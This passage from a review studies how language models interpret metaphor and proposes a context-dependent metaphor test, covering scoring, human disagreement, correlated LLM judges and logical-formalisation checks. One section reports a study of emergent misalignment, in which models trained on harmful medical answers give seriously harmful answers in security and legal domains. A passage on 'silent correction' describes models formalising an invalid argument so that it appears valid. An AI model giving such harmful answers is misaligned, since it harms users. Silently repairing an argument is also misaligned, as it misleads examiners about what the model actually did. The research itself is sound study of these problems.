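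Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, found another general signal. They compared words in literal and metaphorical sentences, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes", and measured whether the changes to a word's activations followed one pattern across the layers or combined short-range and long-range patterns. The changes combined more patterns for metaphorical words in all five models, which ranged from 124 million to 20 billion parameters. Literal sentences of differing complexity did not show this effect. The effect also appeared when they compared metaphors with literal sentences with matched meanings, so it did not come from the message alone. This fits the proposal to give a metaphor a pair of intensions, because the model's processing distinguishes the metaphor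 from its paraphrase. But the measure would be high for a good metaphor whatever its source and target.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) reports evidence against a single signal for metaphor. The study compared literal and metaphorical uses of "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy" in Phi-2, a small model from 2023. For each word, Tuomi subtracted one set of activations from the other and looked up which words the difference favoured. These included "tense" and "mood" for a cold reception, and "gifted" and "grades" for a bright class. The directions of the differences were fairly similar for "cold" and "heavy", whose metaphorical uses both concern feelings (0.58, where 1 means identical), while the direction for "bright" was almost unrelated to the others.

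Tuomi then took a passage about a sharp review and added the direction from emotional to physical cold. Phi-2 continued "The tone was" with "below zero", whereas a general switch from metaphorical to literal should have produced something about blades. The effect required three times the normal strength, and even the direction for "heavy" did not shift "heavy" to its literal sense.

These directions depend on the source and the target, as a mapping should, but the literal passage about cold ended with "The temperature was" and the metaphorical one with "The atmosphere was". A model would predict different words after these phrases even without a preceding metaphor, so the directions may represent the change of subject. As a better test, Tuomi proposes taking a direction for emotion from unrelated sentences and checking whether it can turn new words into metaphors.

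### Metaphors in harmful training data

Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, changed the metaphors in a model's training data rather than intervening on its activations. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one field may begin to give harmful answers in others. They suspected that metaphors help this misalignment spread. "Bypass", for example, can describe going round a physical obstacle, a medical precaution or a security system.

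In one experiment, researchers trained models on about 19,000 harmful medical answers. They masked 49,772 expressions that a language model had identified as metaphors in one version, and the same number of random tokens in the other. The table shows how many of the models' answers to non-medical questions were seriously harmful.

| Model | Questions | Random masking | Metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
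| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | General (TruthfulQA) | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | Legal | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | General (TruthfulQA) | 50.8% | 46.0% |

Masking the words that the detector marked as metaphors reduced the spread in every case, though only slightly in the smaller model. But the detector was poor. On a standard test, only 49 per cent of the words it marked were metaphors, and it found only 45 per cent of the metaphors present. Hu and colleagues correctly argue that missed metaphors make the experiment conservative, but the words wrongly marked as metaphors are a more serious problem. A metaphor detector will tend to mark verbs and nouns that carry a lot of meaning, while random masking also removes words like "the" and "of".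 Masking the marked words may therefore have removed more of the harmful advice itself, leaving less to spread. Masking literal words of the same kinds would have been a better control.

Another experiment trained the models on poems before training them on harmful answers. After training on harmful medical answers, Qwen3-32B gave seriously harmful answers to 24.5 per cent of security questions without the poems and 53.8 per cent with them. For the smaller model, trained on harmful legal answers, the rate rose from 7.0 per cent without the poems to 16.4 per cent with them, and to 12.9 per cent when the detected metaphors in the poems were masked. Much of the effect therefore remained without those metaphors, and masking random words might also have reduced it.

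The researchers also examined features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable topic, including one for evading controls. Features linked to harmful answers both inside and outside medicine changed less when the metaphors were masked, so words shared between fields plausibly help a model connect them. But a shared feature for evasion is more like Glucksberg's wider category, which covers both physical jails and unpleasant jobs, than like a mapping between counterparts. The experiment also measured harmful advice, not whether the model understood a single metaphor correctly.

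### How well the logical description fits

The formal theories divide the interpretation of a metaphor into steps. The evidence that language models compute these steps is strongest for marking an expression as metaphorical and weakest for selecting the relevant property, a step that most of the theories leave unexplained. Llama selected a property when it described the icy pavement as unfriendly, but the steering experiment doesn't show how.

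There is some evidence that language models represent counterparts in analogies, but not in the all-or-nothing way of Steinhart's definition, where f either maps the sun to Juliet or doesn't. A model's activations are similar to some degree, and some of the matches can be with a wrong story. This is closer to Holyoak and Thagard's ACME, in which competing pairs gain and lose support, than to a truth condition.

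A network might compute f by addition. To show this for the lawyer metaphor, researchers would have to find a single list of numbers that, when added to the network's representations of the shark, its prey and the hunt, gives those of the lawyer, her opponents and the lawsuit. The metaphor experiments described here looked at one word at a time, so they could not have detected such a mapping even if the models used one.

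## What would a test built on these theories need?

The theories of metaphor have gaps, but most describe something a listener has to work out, and a test designer can make each of these a requirement. The resulting test is stricter than one based on labelling isolated sentences or choosing between two paraphrases.

### What each theory requires

The answer key has to state the facts about the source and the target that the metaphor relies on, and the mapping between them. Steinhart's truth conditions require both, and Gentner and Bowdle's theory also requires a mapping. The test should give the model the facts about the target, which a listener would usually know from the conversation, but not the facts about the source, because finding those is the hardest part of the interpretation.

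Possible-worlds semantics provides the form of the questions, which ask whether a conclusion follows from a metaphor. If a metaphor has truth conditions, some conclusions follow from it and others don't. A test needs both kinds, because otherwise a model that agreed with everything would get full marks. Gentner's contrast between relations and attributes helps with writing the conclusions that don't follow. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) gives Gentner's term "mere appearance" for a match that rests mainly on attributes. A conclusion based on such a match is useful for catching a model that picks the source's most striking feature.

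Stern and Leezenberg both hold that the content of a metaphor depends on the context, so a test should present each sentence in at least two contexts that require different answers. *Enhancing multimodal analogical reasoning with Logic Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that people and systems need extra context to agree reliably on the properties a metaphor conveys. Many tests provide no context. For example, a prompt in *The Geometry of Metaphor* labels "The moon is young" as metaphoric, although an astronomer could mean it literally.

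A listener also has to keep the metaphorical reading when the metaphor is only part of a sentence. *Metaphor and Subsentential Pragmatics* (Genovesi 2026) discusses Catherine Wearing's example "He'll shy away from the idea or I'm a six-toed sloth". In this newer version of Genovesi's account, the listener first understands only that the speaker is using a word to attribute some relevant property, and may identify the property later. Questions with "not", "if" and "believes" can show whether a model has identified the property.

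Test items that use "believes" need particular care. *Whose Metaphor?* (Chen 2021) distinguishes five readings of "John believes that a cure for terrorism is needed". The comparison with disease may be John's, that of the person reporting his belief, or both, and John may actually think of terrorism as a beast. A fair question should therefore ask what John believes about terrorism, not whether he thinks of it as a disease.

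In Vogel's system, accepting one metaphor changes how a listener interprets the next sentence, so a test also needs a later sentence that relies on the metaphor. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found an effect of shared wording, so each item needs a literal version as a control, to show whether the metaphor is what makes it difficult. An absurd version, as a second control, would show whether the model would find a meaning in any sentence, even nonsense.

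### "The archive is a reef"

Suppose Nora tells Theo, "The archive is a reef." In context A, she is explaining how a town archive came about. Over several decades, volunteers each added one box of papers, and the boxes stayed when the volunteers left. In context B, she is preparing Theo for his first visit. Visitors who go in without a guide lose months, because only the guides know how the shelves are arranged.

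The examiner's key contains the facts that polyps are the tiny animals that build a reef and that a pilot guides ships through difficult waters.

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Source facts | Each polyp adds a skeleton to the reef. The skeletons stay when the polyps are gone. | A reef delays ships that have no pilot. Pilots know the reef. |
| Target facts | Each volunteer adds a box to the archive. The boxes stay when the volunteers are gone. | The archive delays visitors who have no guide. Guides know the archive. |
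| Mapping | reef → archive, polyp → volunteer, skeleton → box | reef → archive, ship → visitor, pilot → guide |

A reef can do much worse to a ship than delay it, but the key uses "delays" to avoid explaining one metaphor with another.

The examiner asks each of the following questions in a separate conversation, after giving the context and Nora's remark.

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does Nora mean that the archive grew from many small contributions? | yes | no |
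| 2. Does Nora mean that the archive is colourful? | no | no |
| 3. Theo replies, "Well, the museum isn't a reef." Is he denying that the museum is hard to use without a guide? | no | yes |
| 4. Nora adds, "If the museum is a reef, I'll write an article about it." They learn that the museum grew from hundreds of small gifts and that visitors easily find their way around. Has Nora committed herself to writing the article? | yes | no |
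| 5. Theo replies, "My sister believes that the museum is a reef." Does he mean that his sister thinks the museum is hard to use without a guide? | no | yes |
| 6. Nora adds, "The museum is one too." Does she mean that the museum grew from many small contributions? | yes | no |

Five of the six answers change with the context. A model that always associates reefs with slow growth would answer all six questions correctly in context A, but only the colour question correctly in context B.

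Question 1 is the easiest to answer without understanding the metaphor, because context A mentions the volunteers and their boxes. A model could match the question with the context. Matching is harder for questions 3 to 6, because neither context mentions the museum. The model has to apply to the museum what "reef" meant when Nora said it of the archive. Question 5 works whether the comparison with a reef is Theo's or his sister's. In context B, Theo's report would be fair even if she had called the museum a maze.

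For the literal control, the examiner replaces "is a reef" with "grew from many small contributions" in context A and with "is hard to use without a guide" in context B, and adjusts the grammar of the later sentences. The correct answers stay the same. If the model still gets question 4 wrong, its problem is with "if" rather than the metaphor. People should write these versions and then recheck the answer key, since some of the automatic paraphrases that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri used changed the correct answer.

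For the absurd control, Nora says "The archive is a teaspoon" in both contexts, and the later sentences change to match. Every answer should be "no". A model that answers "yes" to question 1 in context A probably took its answer from the volunteers without using any information about the source. Human readers should try the control first, because an ingenious reader might find a meaning for the teaspoon, as Steinhart did for "Time is an uncle".

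A harder version would leave out the volunteers and the lost visitors, and state only that Nora is describing the archive's history or warning Theo about it. The model would then have to use facts about reefs to work out what she might be claiming, as someone who has never met Dana must do with "My lawyer is a shark". This is closer to how people learn from metaphors, but readers would probably agree less often about the answers.

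### One mark for six answers

The examiner could give one mark for each correct answer, or a single mark for getting all six right. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right and its errors are independent, it averages 80 per cent under the first scheme but gets all six right only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). A model that guesses averages 50 per cent under the first scheme and gets all six right about 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). The table also shows how often a model would get all twelve answers right across the two contexts.

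| Chance of getting each question right | All six right | All twelve right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a model chooses the right interpretation for 76 per cent of items like this one and the interpretation from the other context for the rest, and applies its choice consistently. When it chooses wrongly, it gets only the question about colour right. Its average score is (0.76 × 6 + 0.24 × 1) / 6, which is also 80 per cent, but it gets all six questions right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent if its errors were independent.

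An examiner can therefore learn more from the two scores together than from either alone. A model that gets 80 per cent of the answers right but few items completely right probably has trouble applying an interpretation. If almost 80 per cent of its items are completely right too, it usually has trouble choosing the interpretation. The comparison requires both contexts, because a model that can only associate reefs with growth would look perfect if tested only in context A.

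### When careful readers disagree

The answer key treats each question as having one correct answer, but people often disagree about inferences even when there is no metaphor. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five people whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All five agreed on only 105 of 225 items. People were fairly confident even when they disagreed. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 4.7 on items that split them three to two and 5.4 on unanimous items. The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators had labelled "neither", so people might agree more often about clearer inferences.

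In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) examined 3,113 items with 100 human answers each and found that words such as "not", "every" and "most" explained only a few per cent of the variation in answers. People can disagree just as much without these words. Given that tourist offices "can be very helpful", 25 people thought it followed that some are very unhelpful, 26 thought this contradicted it and 49 thought it did neither. However, Choi's method did not cover "if", and all the items came from a collection that earlier annotators had found divisive.

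An examiner could compare the model with the spread of human answers. If 70 of 100 readers answer "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the model's probability differs from the readers' proportion by 0.2. This is fairer than marking the other 30 readers wrong, but the spread depends on which people the examiner asks. *Threading the Needle* (2025) compared four sets of inference judgements from different groups of people, and the labels kept the same order of popularity in only 43 per cent of the comparisons.

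Some disagreement between annotators also comes from poor preparation. In *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (2026), two annotators marked model-written interpretations of metaphors about immigration, abortion and gun control on five yes-or-no criteria. They agreed less on the immigration metaphors, mainly because one of them applied the criteria differently. Annotators should therefore practise together before an examiner treats their differences as evidence of ambiguity.

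When human coders still disagree after practice, a model's failure to match the majority is weak evidence of a mistake. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models disagree with human coders mostly on texts that the coders also disagree about. Such texts could still be useful as test items, but they should be scored separately from items with clear answers.

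Scoring each question separately against the spread of readers' answers creates another problem for this test. Suppose that 70 of 100 readers in context A think Nora is talking about growth, and 30 think she is warning Theo. Each reader answers consistently, so each of the five questions that depend on the interpretation splits them 70 to 30. A model that matched these proportions by answering each question independently would get a perfect score. But it would mix the two interpretations 83 per cent of the time, although no reader mixed them.

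A better test would record each reader's complete set of six answers and give the model credit for any set that a substantial share of careful readers gave. The examiner would have to decide what share is enough, perhaps a fifth of them, before seeing the model's answers.

Two sets of answers can match even when the reasons behind them differ. Riedler and colleagues had the same people judge each conclusion twice, first from a caption and then from the photograph it described. In 157 of the 850 pairs of answers they examined, a person gave the same answer for a different reason. A model could likewise answer question 1 correctly because archives generally grow slowly. Asking it to explain its answers would help detect this, but someone would then have to mark the explanations.

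### Metaphors that a model has read before

A model could explain "Juliet is the sun" by repeating what critics have written about it. Cavell's paraphrase of the line, for example, is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is free online. A correct explanation of this line is therefore little evidence of how the model would handle a metaphor that nobody has explained.

Fig-QA was designed to avoid this problem. *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (2022) explains that people were asked to invent creative phrases, many of which had probably never appeared in any training text. The paired format also kept a model from relying on common word associations. Both ideas are still good, but the phrases have been public since 2022, and newer models may have trained on them.

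A new sentence can contain a conventional metaphor. "The committee attacked her proposal" may be new, but "attack" has a dictionary sense that covers arguments. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* notes that even human annotators find it hard to separate novel metaphors from conventional ones. An examiner could check dictionaries and search for earlier uses, but neither can establish that a model's training data contained no similar comparison.

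Changing the context is a stronger safeguard, because a model can't answer correctly in both A and B from a single memorised paraphrase of "The archive is a reef". Changing the context doesn't help if the model has memorised the whole item with its answers, so the examiner has to keep the items private and replace any that become public.

### When another model does the marking

A simple program can mark the yes-or-no answers. Explanations and free paraphrases need a reader, which for thousands of answers is now often another language model. That model may share the tested model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. Judges also underrated models more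 accurate than themselves. If a judge always associates reefs with danger, it will mark a good explanation in context A as wrong.

Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The average correlation was 0.84, and a relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

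Using several judges helps less when they make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of the paper's comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence didn't support this.

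*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places. All the judges may have read too literally, though the data couldn't separate this from other possible causes. Literal reading would be especially harmful in a test of metaphor, because the judge would approve the misreadings that the test should catch.

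Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For the reef item, people could mark a few hundred explanations, including some fluent explanations of the wrong resemblance. If the judges accept those wrong explanations, the examiner should not use the judges to mark the rest.

### Asking for the mapping in logical notation

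An examiner could avoid some of this marking by asking the model to write its facts and mapping in logical notation. For context A, a good answer might be:

- Source: adds(polyp, skeleton, reef); stays_after(skeleton, polyp)
- Target: adds(volunteer, box, archive); stays_after(box, volunteer)
- Mapping: polyp → volunteer; skeleton → box; reef → archive

A program can check the mapping by replacing each item in the source facts with its counterpart and looking for the resulting facts among the target facts. Here it finds both. If the model had swapped two counterparts, mapping the polyp to the box and the skeleton to the volunteer, the program would look for adds(box, volunteer, archive), fail to find it and reject the mapping.

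But the program would also accept occupies(reef, seabed) and occupies(archive, basement), with the reef mapped to the archive and the seabed to the basement. This mapping preserves the relation but has nothing to do with what Nora meant. The program would also accept the facts about ships and pilots in context A if the model added matching facts about visitors. It can test whether the mapping preserves relations, but not whether the model has chosen apt facts.

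Researchers who translate mathematics and software requirements into logic have the same difficulty. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A proof assistant accepts all three as well-formed, but only one expresses the theorem. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes it false. The third reverses two quantifiers, so it means only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, warn that a machine-checked proof of something narrower than the author requested "is worthless but passes every check".

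One proposed safeguard is round-trip translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), models translated rules from two Texas legal codes into logic, back into English and into logic again. A program tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so the check is informative for laws.

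A model can pass the round-trip test without interpreting the metaphor, by translating Reef(archive) as "The archive is a reef" and then back to Reef(archive). It can also pass with a wrong interpretation. In context A, a model might translate Nora's remark as hard_to_use(archive), then as "The archive is hard to use", and then as hard_to_use(archive) again. The test misses the mistake in the first translation because it only checks whether the model preserves an interpretation it already has.

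Models can also repair an argument that they should reject. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction, where the original reasoning is invalid but the formal version is true. A model asked to formalise "The archive is a reef, so it is colourful" might add the premise that the archive looks like a reef. The conclusion would then follow, and the examiner would not see that the model had failed to reject the original argument.

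*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), on formalising a reference work of mathematics, concludes that no single check can establish that a translation is faithful, and combines several, including one for vacuous proofs. A test of metaphor could include a similar check by trying the same relations with unrelated sources. A kettle occupies a stove, so the mapping based on "occupies" would also make "The archive is a kettle" true, and the examiner could reject the mapping as too general. The facts about polyps would pass this check, but so would those about ships, which are also specific enough but belong to the other context.

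To exclude those, the examiner could allow only target facts that the context contains. The program could then derive the answers to the six questions from the model's mapping and compare them with the key. This would show whether the model's answers agree with its own stated interpretation. It also means that the people who write the context and the key have already decided which facts are relevant. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) observes that an ambiguous sentence may have no single formal counterpart. "The archive is a reef" is ambiguous in this way without a context.

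### What six answers would miss

Because the key consists of facts and mappings, the test would favour metaphors based on analogies. An examiner would find it hard to write a mapping for "warm reception" and the other sensory metaphors that Steinhart at first set aside. A test made only of items like the reef would leave out many everyday metaphors.

Yes-or-no questions also capture only part of a metaphor's tone. The examiner could ask whether Nora admires the archive, and the answer would probably be "yes" in context A. But a reef consists largely of the skeletons of dead animals, which may remind a reader of the volunteers who have since died and make the remark sound mournful. A model could answer all six questions correctly without any sign of noticing this, and a seventh question about it would suggest the idea to the model. *Showing, Telling and Seeing* argues that metaphors depend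 on using one thing as a perspective for thinking about another. The six questions test some conclusions a listener can draw from that perspective, but not whether the listener can use it to think of anything new.

The test would also require a yes or no answer where the speaker left the matter open. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which speakers are fully responsible for what they strongly imply, and less so for further conclusions that a listener may or may not draw. From context A, a listener could reasonably conclude that nobody planned the archive, but Nora might be surprised to hear that she had said it, so neither "yes" nor "no" would accurately describe whether she meant it.

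A follower of Davidson would object to the whole answer key. Leezenberg quotes the line "seeing as is not seeing that", which implies that seeing the archive as a reef is different from learning that it grew slowly. Question 5 would also lose its fixed answer, because on Lepore and Stone's account of belief reports, the answer would depend on the similarities that Theo's sister finds, and she might find different ones from Nora. In *Embedded Metaphor and Perspective Shifting*, Chen and Stevens (2024) regard metaphors inside such reports as a serious challenge to views that deny metaphorical meaning.

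Such an examiner would test what the model can do with the metaphor. Lepore and Stone discuss swimming coaches who tell their pupils to let a wave flow along the body with each stroke. A pupil who understands this swims better, even if she can't describe the movement in literal terms. The examiner could similarly give the model Nora's remark and ask it to write a leaflet for the archive's visitors. A good leaflet might advise visitors to book a guide in context B and invite them to add a box of their own in context A.

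The examiner could also ask the model to continue the image. Lepore and Stone quote a comic exchange about avoiding people unlike oneself, in which Stephen Colbert praises his car's power windows. His guest proposes another window between the seats, and Colbert suggests separate oxygen systems. Neither man states a conclusion, but each clearly understands the other. In a blind comparison of the model's continuations with people's, human judges could say whether each one made them notice something about the archive.

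Two very different continuations could both get full marks, and an explanation that only restated the key might get none. This method would reward imagery and suggestion, which the six questions don't measure. It would also need many more human judges, because another language model might approve of a continuation just because it would have written the same one.
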